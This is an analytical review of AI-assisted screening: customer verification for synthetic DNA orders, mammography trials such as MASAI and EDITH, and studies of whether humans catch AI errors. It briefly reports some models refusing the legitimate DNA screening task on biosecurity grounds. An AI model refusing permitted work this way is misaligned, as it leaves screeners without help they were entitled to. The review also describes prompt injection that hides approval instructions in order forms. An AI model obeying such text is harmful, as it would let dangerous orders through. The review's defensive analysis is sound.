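In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) built profiles of 41 real researchers found through publications, patents and news articles. Of these, 27 worked with sequences of concern at universities or companies, and seven did so at institutions on a US government list of sanctioned and restricted organisations. The last seven were biologists whose known work involved no such sequences. The team paired every profile with an invented order for a sequence of concern, so a good screener should have noticed that the last seven had no obvious reason to place one.

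Each screener, human or AI, had five tasks:

| Task | What the screener had to establish |
|---|---|
| Affiliation | Whether the customer currently works at the institution they name |
| Institution type | Whether it is a genuine life-science organisation |
| Email | Whether the customer's email domain belongs to that institution |
| Sanctions | Whether the customer or institution is on a sanctions or export control list |
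| Background | What the customer or institution has published, patented or done that relates to the order |

For each of the first four tasks, the screener answered "flag", "no flag" or "undetermined", and the lead author graded the answer by hand. Two more checks covered source quality and source fidelity. To pass the first, every cited source had to be independent of the customer and have editorial oversight, so a government registry passed and a LinkedIn page failed. To pass the second, the sources had to support the claims. The background task had the same two checks, plus one for whether the screener had found work at least as relevant as the item that led the team to the customer. In total, there were 15 pass-or-fail checks per customer.

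The team tested five language models, each in two set-ups. In one, the model could only search the web. In the other, it could also search the US sanctions list, a database of biology papers called Europe PMC, and ORCID, a registry of researchers' careers and publications. The team excluded several models, including GPT-5, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. A DNA company could face the same problem if an update made its model more cautious.

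Two of the paper's coauthors formed the human comparison group, and each screened about half the profiles. Neither was a trained professional screener, but one had spent over a year developing tools and standards for this kind of screening, and the other builds compliance software for DNA companies.

### Where the ten-point gap comes from

The best set-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with all the tools, passed 89.8% of the checks, while the humans passed 79.7%. Google has since superseded that model. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a summary of the preprint, rounds these figures to 90% and about 80%. A reader could easily take this to mean that the model judged customers better than the humans did.

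On the flags themselves, the model scored 90.2% and the humans 89.0%, a difference of about two flags in 164 (41 customers with four flags each). This doesn't prove that the model is better or that the two are equally good, because a sample this size can reliably detect only differences of roughly 10 to 14 percentage points.

Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the other 11 checks, which cover sources and relevance. If the overall score weights every check equally, the models passed about 90% of these and the humans about 76%. Good sources matter because a reviewer needs them to verify a report. But the comparison favoured the models. The team had refined the models' instructions repeatedly, while the humans worked from an earlier version and never saw the precise scoring rules. The humans also sometimes skipped the remaining checks after finding an institution on a sanctions list,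 which was a reasonable way to save time, but each empty answer counted as a failure.

The grading adds some uncertainty. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded sources and relevance. The lead author regraded 135 of its verdicts and agreed with 83%. Acelas and colleagues report that chance alone would produce 63% agreement, and give a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures don't fit together, because

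kappa = (0.83 − 0.63) ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.54.

One of them is presumably a slip, and the grader may be somewhat less reliable than the paper suggests. The grader also belongs to the same family as the winning model, but bias towards its own family probably doesn't explain the win, since Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search alone had the lowest overall score of the ten set-ups.

The extra tools helped most with sanctions, but made the models worse at finding relevant work by industry customers. Models with the tools searched the web less, so they probably missed patents and news articles that academic databases don't cover. A company that added a good database to its pipeline could lose evidence this way even if every component worked.

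### A decision in 72 seconds

The human screeners took an average of 15.6 minutes per customer, which costs $14.04 at the assumed wage of $54 an hour. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, screening cost $1.18 per customer, with $0.10 for gathering the information and $1.08 for human review, which pays for 72 seconds at the same wage.

In those 72 seconds, the reviewer has to read the report and decide whether to ship the order, reject it or ask for more documents. Acelas and colleagues timed this step but did not evaluate the decisions. Their accuracy figures are for one component, and there is no such figure for the whole pipeline.

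A slower review would still save money. The total would be $4.60 if the reviewer took five minutes and $9.10 if they took ten, which is still about a third below the manual cost. IFP puts a typical gene-length order at $70 to $210, so even with a ten-minute review, the total would be 4% to 13% of the order's price, and only flagged orders need it. A company could therefore use part of the saving to pay people to open the sources.

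Neither total includes writing to the customer or checking the reply. Acelas and colleagues cite a British estimate of £73 per flagged order for customer screening, which is several times their own figure for manual work. Much of the cost may therefore lie in steps they didn't test.

### Why better evidence may not produce better decisions

At 90.2% accuracy, Gemini got about 16 flags wrong. Those errors could have affected as few as 4 of the 41 customers or as many as 16, so between 10% and 39% of the reports would have misled a reviewer who accepted every flag.

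Smaller errors were more common. Around 15% of responses, from humans and models together, contained some factual inaccuracy. If such errors were independent, the share of five-part reports with at least one would be

1 − 0.85^5 ≈ 56%.

Most of these mistakes were harmless. Of 126 wrong flags that the team analysed, only one came from misreading a source. But a reviewer who checks sources and keeps finding only trivial mistakes has good reason to stop checking, and will then miss the rare serious one.

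A small side experiment produced exactly that kind of mistake. The team gave all ten set-ups a fabricated customer from "PathoSense Labs", whose web address differed from that of a real Belgian biotech company only in its ending. Every set-up caught most of the warning signs, but eight were fooled by the institution. Most of them found accurate information about the real company and used it to clear the fake one. Such a report can cite excellent sources that fully support its claims about the Belgian company and still be wrong about the customer, so better scores for source quality would not help. The reviewer would have to compare the two web addresses. That takes a few seconds, but only a reviewer who is still suspicious would think to do it.

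An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a person gathering evidence by hand gets the decisive fact right for 80% of malicious customers, and a careful reviewer catches half of the remaining errors. Together they stop 80% + 10% = 90%. If a model gets the fact right 90% of the time but the reviewer no longer opens the sources and catches nothing, the result is still 90%, because the reviewer's lapse cancels the model's ten-point advantage. If that advantage were only one point, as it was for flags in the study, the new arrangement would stop 81%, compared with 90% before.

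The main sample can't settle the question because it contained no malicious customers. All 41 were real researchers with a public record, so the study measured whether screeners could confirm facts about people who were easy to look up. Technicians, students and new companies were also under-represented. They may be honest and still look suspicious because there is little public information about them, and an overcautious reviewer would delay their work.

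Companies' own records are unlikely to fill the gap. IFP knows of no case in which somebody used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, so a reviewer who approved every past customer would look almost perfect. Attackers can also adapt to the model. Acelas and colleagues warn about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the model in a web page or order form, for example telling it to approve the customer. They recommend keeping customers' text in clearly marked fields and checking each flag against facts the tools have verified.

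### Testing the customer and the sequence together

Several groups have proposed testing the full process. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the American engineering biology consortium EBRC, describes a plan to place orders from invented customers, for sequences of varying risk, through companies' normal ordering systems. Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, proposes that federally authorised testers place orders containing sequences of concern, and eventually try to deceive staff or split a dangerous sequence into fragments.

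Like NIST's upcoming simulated attacks on suppliers, these plans cover seeded orders, but they don't specify how to measure what the reviewer adds to the AI's report. The design below is a suggested way to measure this, not a published protocol.

Each test case would be a customer paired with a sequence, because neither has a right answer alone. Testers would agree on the right verdict beforehand:

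| Customer | Sequence | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine researcher with relevant papers | Gene from a listed virus | Ship after checks |
| Genuine biologist with no related work | Gene from a listed virus | Ask for an explanation |
| New company with few public records | Gene from a listed virus | Ask for documents |
| Impostor using a look-alike company | Gene from a listed virus | Refuse and report |
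| Vaccine researcher with relevant papers | Ordinary laboratory gene | Ship without follow-up |

When the verdict is "ask", testers would also prepare the customer's reply and a final answer. Carter and colleagues think customer screening is currently too inconsistent to certify, and propose starting with a minimum that all responsible companies accept, such as extra checks on anyone who tries to stay anonymous. The first test cases could come from that minimum. They also want sequence tools to report risk on a shared scale, which would let reviewers match the depth of the customer check to the danger of the sequence.

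Reviewers must not know which cases are seeded. As with the fictional bombs in airport scanners, the cases would arrive among real ones, and reviewers would learn the answers afterwards. An invented customer needs a working website, email address and telephone number, or reviewers will soon recognise the fakes. Somebody outside the review team would keep the list of seeded cases and stop any seeded order after the reviewer's decision and before the company made the DNA.

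In some planted test cases, testers would change one item, such as the institution's address, in an otherwise accurate AI report to measure how often reviewers catch the AI's errors. In others, reviewers would gather the evidence themselves, without an AI report. Comparing the two groups would show whether the AI improves the final decision.

The log for each case would include the original report, the sources the reviewer opened, the time taken, the decision and the reason for any override. An override rate alone is hard to interpret, because a rate of 2% could mean that the model is excellent or that reviewers have stopped reading. With seeded cases, testers can count how many overrides corrected an error and how many introduced one. The records that the new US policy requires may not show what reviewers looked at, so a company may have to record that as well.

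The main score would be for the two checks' joint verdict, because a malicious order gets through if either check fails. If sequence screening flags 96.75% of dangerous orders, the median in NIST's July test, and reviewers refuse 80% of the malicious customers whose orders it flags, the pipeline stops about 77% of malicious orders. Perfect sequence screening would raise that only to 80%. Because a company could stop every attacker by refusing everybody, testers should also report how many legitimate customers are refused or delayed, broken down by region and type of institution.

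Such a test would need many cases. By the rule of three, a company that stopped all of 60 malicious orders could still be missing 5% of such orders. If AI assistance raised the share stopped from 80% to 90%, a test would need roughly 200 malicious cases with the AI and 200 without it to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies could hide that many in their normal work, so several would have to pool their results.

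They might also have to keep some of those results secret. IFP mentions three studies, one with EBRC, whose results remain unpublished, partly to avoid disclosing specific weaknesses. Pooled figures, such as the share of altered reports that reviewers caught, would be safer to publish.

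## Breast cancer screening: from algorithm scores to a randomised trial

Researchers have tested AI more thoroughly in breast screening than in luggage, identity or DNA screening. They have run algorithms on stored mammograms, tried them alongside radiologists and, in Sweden, followed more than 100,000 women for two years to count the cancers that screening missed.

An older generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms came into use in the early 2000s. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it produced too many false marks. A large study of ordinary clinics found that the software did not improve accuracy and, by some measures, reduced it.

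Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists usually discuss the case and decide whether to call the woman back. This discussion is called a consensus conference or arbitration. Double reading finds more cancers than single reading but takes about twice the work, and radiologists are scarce. Programmes therefore want AI to find more cancers and to save time, but these aims can conflict.

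### The algorithm alone

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots an algorithm's sensitivity against its false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Ciurescu and colleagues combined 14 studies of algorithms working alone, covering 1.2 million examinations and 9,392 cancers. The average AUC was 0.890, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.858 to 0.915 shows the uncertainty in that average. A clinic about to install an algorithm needs the prediction interval instead, 0.731 to 0.960, which estimates where the result in one new setting would fall.

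An idealised example shows how wide that range is. If the scores of women with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width, and the clinic accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, an AUC of 0.96 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 80%, an AUC of 0.89 to 54%, and an AUC of 0.73 to 22%. Real scores don't follow these curves exactly, but the clinic could end up with anything from an excellent tool to a nearly useless one.

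It is hard to predict how accurate an AI system will be in a particular screening programme. Accuracy did not improve measurably between 2019 and 2025, and studies that added extra cancers to the sample found about the same AUC as studies of ordinary screening. Four European studies averaged 0.928, and six from outside Europe and North America averaged 0.840. But the regions also differed in their products and ways of reading, so Ciurescu and colleagues treat a regional effect as a hypothesis. Radiologists' accuracy varied too. In one study they reached 0.93 and the AI 0.83 on the same mammograms, while in a Korean study they reached 0.74 and the AI 0.80.

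Another weakness of the AUC is that it averages over thresholds no screening programme would use. Nine studies also reported results at a single threshold, with an average sensitivity of 73.3% and specificity of 92.4%. Among 10,000 women of whom 60 have cancer, such an algorithm would flag 44 of the cancers and about 755 healthy women. These averages combine studies that chose their thresholds in different ways. Three matched the AI's specificity to a human reader's, and four used a cut-off from the vendor or the model itself. Two chose the best threshold on the same data they used for testing, which makes their results look better than they are.

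Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that a programme should test an algorithm locally before using it. They are right, but even a large local test can be imprecise. A test on 10,000 examinations with about 60 cancers would measure a sensitivity near 73% only to within about 11 percentage points.

### Four places for the AI

A programme also has to decide where to put the AI among its readers, because the same scores can lead to different decisions.

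| Role | What the AI does | Who can still find a cancer that the AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Its score determines whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram | One radiologist |
| Decision support | It marks suspicious areas for the radiologists | The usual readers, who may find the lack of a mark reassuring |
| Third reader | It reads independently and can send a case to discussion | Two radiologists |
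| Replacement for the second reader | It reads independently alongside one radiologist | One radiologist |

In all four, at least one radiologist reads every mammogram, whereas at the San Francisco airport nobody looked at a bag that the machine had cleared. Some proposals would reduce human reading further. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms, in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Going from two readers to one for every woman cuts human reading by at most 50%, so a 70% cut must leave many mammograms with no human reader.

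ScreenTrustCAD, a study in Stockholm, tested the AI as a third reader and as a replacement for one or both radiologists. Two radiologists and the AI read each mammogram independently, without the radiologists seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This let the researchers compare different combinations of readers on the same women. One radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). All three found more than the two radiologists.

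Using the same women for every comparison removes much of the noise. But no woman in the study had her mammogram read by just one radiologist and the AI, so the researchers could not compare later missed cancers under the different arrangements. They also could not observe how a radiologist reads without a second colleague to catch mistakes. The "AI alone" result still relied on radiologists, who discussed the flagged cases before recalling anyone.

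### What a third reader adds, and what it costs

A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), used the AI in the same way and gives more detail on the costs. It enrolled 15,372 women at six sites of one screening unit and analysed the results of 15,356. Two of ten radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10, and a score of 10 sent the case to the consensus conference.

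| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases discussed | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |

The AI raised detection by 9.5%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 17%. The radiologists found ten more cancers, but they also discussed 861 more cases and recalled 149 more women. That is about 15 recalls for each extra cancer, compared with between six and seven per cancer under double reading. The extra recalls might still be worthwhile for a programme with enough staff.

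Human double reading also found all 13 cancers that the AI missed by scoring them below 10. Four of them were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all luminal A-like, a slow-growing type. This pattern would be a strong reason to keep two human readers if it held up, but Lehnen and colleagues warn that the numbers are small and that other research does not support it.

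If the AI had replaced one radiologist, it and the remaining radiologist would have found about 110 or 111 of the 115 cancers, more than the 105 that two radiologists found. The difference could easily be due to chance. The calculation uses an average of the ten radiologists and assumes that they would read the same way without a human partner.

Lehnen and colleagues also looked for a better threshold. If the software had sent some cases with a score of 9 to discussion and dropped the weakest of those it flagged for calcium deposits alone, it would have found 107 cancers instead of 102. But its referrals would have risen from 1,223 to 1,759. They worked out this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on a new group of women.

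The 115 cancers exclude interval cancers, which are diagnosed after one screening round has missed them and before the next, because the study ended before anyone could count them. All three readers together therefore have a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and double reading has a sensitivity of 91%. Lehnen and colleagues cite earlier estimates that put the sensitivity of double reading in the German programme at only 70% to 72%.

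This gap shows that assuming independent errors would greatly understate the number of missed cancers. The AI and the pair of radiologists both found 92 cancers, the radiologists alone found 13 and the AI alone found 10. If the AI's misses had been independent of the radiologists' misses, all three readers would have missed only one or two cancers (13 × 10 ÷ 92 ≈ 1.4). But if double reading found about 71% of all cancers, as in the earlier estimates, there were about 148 in total, and all three readers missed more than 30.

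Many of those interval cancers were probably invisible at screening. In Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found no abnormality in 69%, even in hindsight. Better reading can therefore reduce the number of interval cancers only up to a point.

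### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) measured interval cancers directly. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. They analysed 105,915 of them, 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group.

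The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara for both triage and decision support. One radiologist read examinations with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image. Unlike the German radiologists, these readers saw the AI's output during their first reading. Low scores were meant to discourage needless recalls, and high scores to make readers look harder.

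The triage rule explains most of the reduction in reading workload. If about 10% of examinations get a score of 10, a hundred examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The trial's measured reduction was 44%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises the trial's first results, an interim safety analysis of 80,033 women. It found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference just missed statistical significance, but the analysis showed that detection had not fallen sharply with fewer readers. In the full trial, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase (95% interval 9% to 51%).

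Detecting more cancers is only indirect evidence of better screening, since some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds. A missed cancer also has more time to grow. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published in the *Lancet* in January.

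| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant and appeared across age groups and levels of breast density. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in women with extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hard to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without.

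Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 338 screen-detected cancers with AI and 262 without:

338 ÷ (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

262 ÷ (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8%.

Most of the improvement in sensitivity came from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, not from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. The source of the improvement matters because any cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, including one that would never have caused symptoms.

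Random assignment makes it likely that the two groups began with similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors had diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group by the end of follow-up. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest must be cancers that doctors would otherwise have found at a later screening or not at all, and two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish between these two kinds.

### Why "12% fewer" says too much

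MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an acceptable amount, called the margin. This design suits a method with some other advantage, in this case less reading for radiologists. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so the AI would pass if the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio stayed below 1.20.

The upper end came to 1.18, so the AI passed, but narrowly. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed it past the margin. At the standard group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Statistics can't determine whether a 44% cut in reading would justify that increase, so somebody has to judge it. A programme with plenty of radiologists might choose a smaller margin.

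Many reports made the result sound stronger than it was. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* accurately reported 12% fewer interval cancers in the trial. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* put a 12% reduction in its headline. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* opened by attributing the reduction to the AI, but later called the numbers of interval cancers comparable.

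The 12% is the difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large increase in interval cancers, but weak evidence for a reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

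A real 12% reduction in interval cancers remains quite possible and would be valuable. If only about 31% of interval cancers are visible on the earlier mammogram, as in the Swiss study, a 12% reduction would mean catching well over a third of the visible ones. But confirming a reduction of that size would take almost 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had.

The same caution applies to the type of cancer. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the control group, 38 large ones compared with 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes compared with 59. All three differences favour the AI group, which is encouraging, but many of the same women appear in each count. Even the largest difference, in aggressive subtypes, would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

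### One country, one product

MASAI tested one AI product in one country's screening programme. After the interim results, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2023) called them very encouraging but wanted many replications before anyone drew general conclusions. According to Lund University, Lång thinks the trial has now demonstrated safety, accuracy and effectiveness. Lång expects the method to spread to other countries with mammography screening because it is simple. Many Swedish regions have already started to use it.

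The method's simplicity makes it easy to adopt but doesn't answer the objection. The wide prediction interval for the AUC means accuracy in Sweden is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. The benefit also depends on what the AI replaces. In the United States and Korea, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for triage to remove.

Studies in other countries support the trial's findings, but none of them repeats the trial. In Korea, the prospective study AI-STREAM found 13.8% more cancers when single readers had AI support. In Germany, PRAIM covered 463,094 women and found 18% more cancers, but the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Those who used it may have differed from those who didn't, or may have used it for different cases. Ciurescu and colleagues combined PRAIM with four other non-randomised studies and found an increase of 22%, with a narrow interval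 of 8% to 37%. They rated the certainty of that evidence as very low, because a large biased study can produce a precise but wrong estimate.

Other critics worried about overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. According to medwireNews (2023), commentators on the interim results asked whether overdiagnosis explained the higher rate of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The later results partly address this concern. Lund University reports that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. According to Lehnen and colleagues, the trial also found more luminal A-like cancers and more cancers of the more aggressive types.

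These findings make it unlikely that all the extra detection was overdiagnosis, but small invasive cancers can be harmless too. The next screening round would be a better test. If the AI mostly found dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer of them in the AI group than in the control group in that round, whereas overdiagnosis would not produce this difference. An effect on deaths would be even more convincing, but Ciurescu and colleagues write that such results are still awaited.

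The trial also tested triage and image marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A hospital that used the triage scores but switched off the marks would be running a pipeline the trial didn't test. Because radiologists saw the scores, the result also depends partly on how they reacted to them, including any automation bias when the software was wrong.

### When the software changes

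A hospital that buys Transpara today may not get version 1.7, the one the trial tested. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's interval cancer result appeared. The newer version has a different architecture and training data from more clinics and makes of scanner.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026), Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. Two radiologists had read each examination without AI. The table shows how many examinations in each group scored 10, the score at which MASAI used a second reader.

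| Type of examination | Total | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at screening | 737 | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancer | 200 | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| Healthy woman recalled | 3,071 | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |
| All examinations | 117,709 | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |

The AUC for both kinds of cancer together rose from 0.908 to 0.928, which a vendor could reasonably present as an improvement. Nearly all of the gain in top scores, however, came from cancers that radiologists had already found. The new version also gave about 24% more top scores (10) to women whom radiologists had wrongly recalled, but only about 5% more to all women without cancer. It seems to agree with radiologists more often, whether they are right or wrong, which would make it more accurate but less independent of them.

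The figure for interval cancers stayed the same even though many individual scores changed. With the update, 23 of the 200 rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell below it, so nearly a quarter would have switched between one reader and two. Eleven of the cancers found at screening also lost their top score, including three that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. Larsen and colleagues were surprised to see this in a newer version.

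The update could still help with interval cancers. The comparison included only 200 of them, so it is compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 6. Larsen and colleagues suggest that version 2.1 might find even more cancers at screening than MASAI reported. They also note that its effect on recalls and false alarms is unknown, because no radiologist acted on its scores.

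The trial's reduction in work probably carries over to an updated version, since the share of examinations with a score of 10 barely changed. Researchers can measure accuracy on stored images again in weeks, as the Norwegian team's method shows, so that result doesn't have to carry over. They could run the new version on MASAI's own images and list every woman whose images would get a different number of readers.

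Findings about the radiologists' behaviour are harder to transfer to a new version. In MASAI they responded to the marks and scores of version 1.7, and tests on stored images can't show how they would respond to different ones. If the new version marks more harmless spots, readers may start to ignore its marks. If it becomes more reliable on obvious cancers, they may trust it more on the difficult ones, where it has not clearly improved. Measuring these effects requires studying radiologists as they work with the new version. The interval cancer result is the hardest to repeat for each version, because MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to publication and few software versions will last that long.

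A programme could install an update in stages, first running both versions side by side and having radiologists review cases where the versions disagree, then watching detection and recall rates closely. This would reveal a serious fault but not a subtle one. At MASAI's rates, screening would find about 64 cancers per 10,000 women with AI and about 50 without it. Chance alone can move the first figure by about 16, so a programme could lose the whole benefit of the AI and not notice for months.

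Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much has changed. The German study used version 1.7.3, which the manufacturer says has the same algorithm as version 1.7.0, used in MASAI. If so, the trial's evidence applies directly to 1.7.3, but a hospital has to either trust the manufacturer or check that both versions give the same scores on the same images.

### The British trial

A British trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will test several products and two ways of using them. The UK government announced it in February 2025 in *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*. The health service launched recruitment on November 23, 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*. The trial's registration gives a first enrolment date nearly seven months earlier. NHS England's *First women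 join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports that Cambridge is the first of 30 sites, with hundreds of women invited so far and nearly 700,000 expected over three years.

ISRCTN's registration, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women and describes three groups. One gets standard double reading. In another, the AI replaces the second reader. In the third, the AI scores each mammogram first, and the score determines whether one or two experts read it. A very high score always leads to arbitration. Each centre is randomly assigned one AI product and uses all three methods, switching between them at random from one clinic day to the next. According to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, the researchers tested four systems for accuracy beforehand.

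Each centre has a set-up period before the comparison begins. During this period, two experts read every mammogram as usual but may also see the AI's result, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). This serves as a local integration test, letting staff check that the software works with their equipment and get used to its output.

The trial also includes women whose mammograms the AI may be unable to read, such as women with breast implants. Two human readers examine these mammograms, but the researchers still count the women in the group to which they were assigned. The results will therefore describe the pipeline as a hospital would run it, including the cases the AI can't read.

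According to the participant sheet, at least two human experts will make final decisions about cancer detection, which presumably means decisions to recall a woman. NHS staff can overrule the AI in every group, but if one expert and the AI both classify a mammogram as normal, no second person checks it for a cancer they missed.

EDITH has two main outcomes, cancer detection and recall. The researchers will regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, roughly what MASAI found, as a meaningful gain, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They will also record the AI's threshold, the experts' experience and how long the experts have been reading, which could help explain why the same product works better at one centre than at another. Near the end, they will compare the participating vendors' products directly by running them on trial mammograms. Vendors are likely to release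 new versions before then, so the researchers will need to know which version scored each woman's mammogram.

Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, told LBC that the trial could free up radiologists' time but would not be a quick fix for the shortage. More than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030.

EDITH's main analysis will come before the researchers have counted interval cancers, so the first results can't settle whether extra detection prevents missed cancers. A later analysis will add interval cancers and those found at the next screening round, which should help researchers assess overdiagnosis. EDITH will include 660,000 women, or about 220,000 in each group, making it about six times the size of MASAI. British women also wait three years between screenings, which gives missed cancers more time to appear. But even if interval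 cancers prove twice as common as in Sweden, each group would need nearly 300,000 women to confirm a 12% reduction reliably. According to the registration, enrolment ends in November 2028 and the final analysis will follow a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up, so the interval cancer results are unlikely before the end of 2031.

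## Experiments on whether people catch the AI's mistakes

The MASAI trial found no large increase in missed cancers, but its results combine cases the AI got right with cases it got wrong. A pipeline can do well on average even if its human reviewers rarely correct the AI. To measure how often reviewers correct it, researchers need to know which cases the AI got wrong and analyse those separately. Some have done this by choosing or inventing the AI's mistakes themselves.

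### Nurses with accurate and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten historical intensive care cases as if they were monitoring the patients remotely. The university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains that participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, annotations pointing out relevant data, both, or neither.

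In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that, compared with working without AI, participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

The percentages measure changes in how well participants separated emergencies from other patients, so a loss can exceed 100%. Suppose that without AI, participants rate their worry at 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients on average, a gap of 3 points. A 60% gain widens the gap to 4.8 points, and a 100% loss closes it. A 120% loss reverses it, so participants rate their worry 0.6 points higher for other patients than for emergencies.

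An average can hide losses this large. If 90% of predictions brought a 60% gain and 10% brought a 108% loss (the midpoints of the two ranges), performance would still improve by about 43% overall. But in that 10% of cases, participants would do slightly worse than if they had ignored the patient's data and guessed.

The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants handled easily on their own, so the two should have complemented each other. But participants misjudged those cases when the prediction was misleading. The annotations didn't prevent these errors, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants were still trying but did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong.

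With 462 participants, effects of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. But most participants were undergraduates, and the study used only ten cases. The large sample does not show how people would respond to other patients or a less prominent display. Participants only rated their concern, so the study did not measure whether they would have acted in time.

The paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on June 18, 2025, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). The university's news report, dated August 18, 2025, adds no independent evidence because it describes the same study, with the same participants, cases and displays. It rounds the gain to between 50% and 60% and the loss to over 100%. In April 2026, Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues published *Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies*, which reviews evaluation methods and does not repeat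 the experiment.

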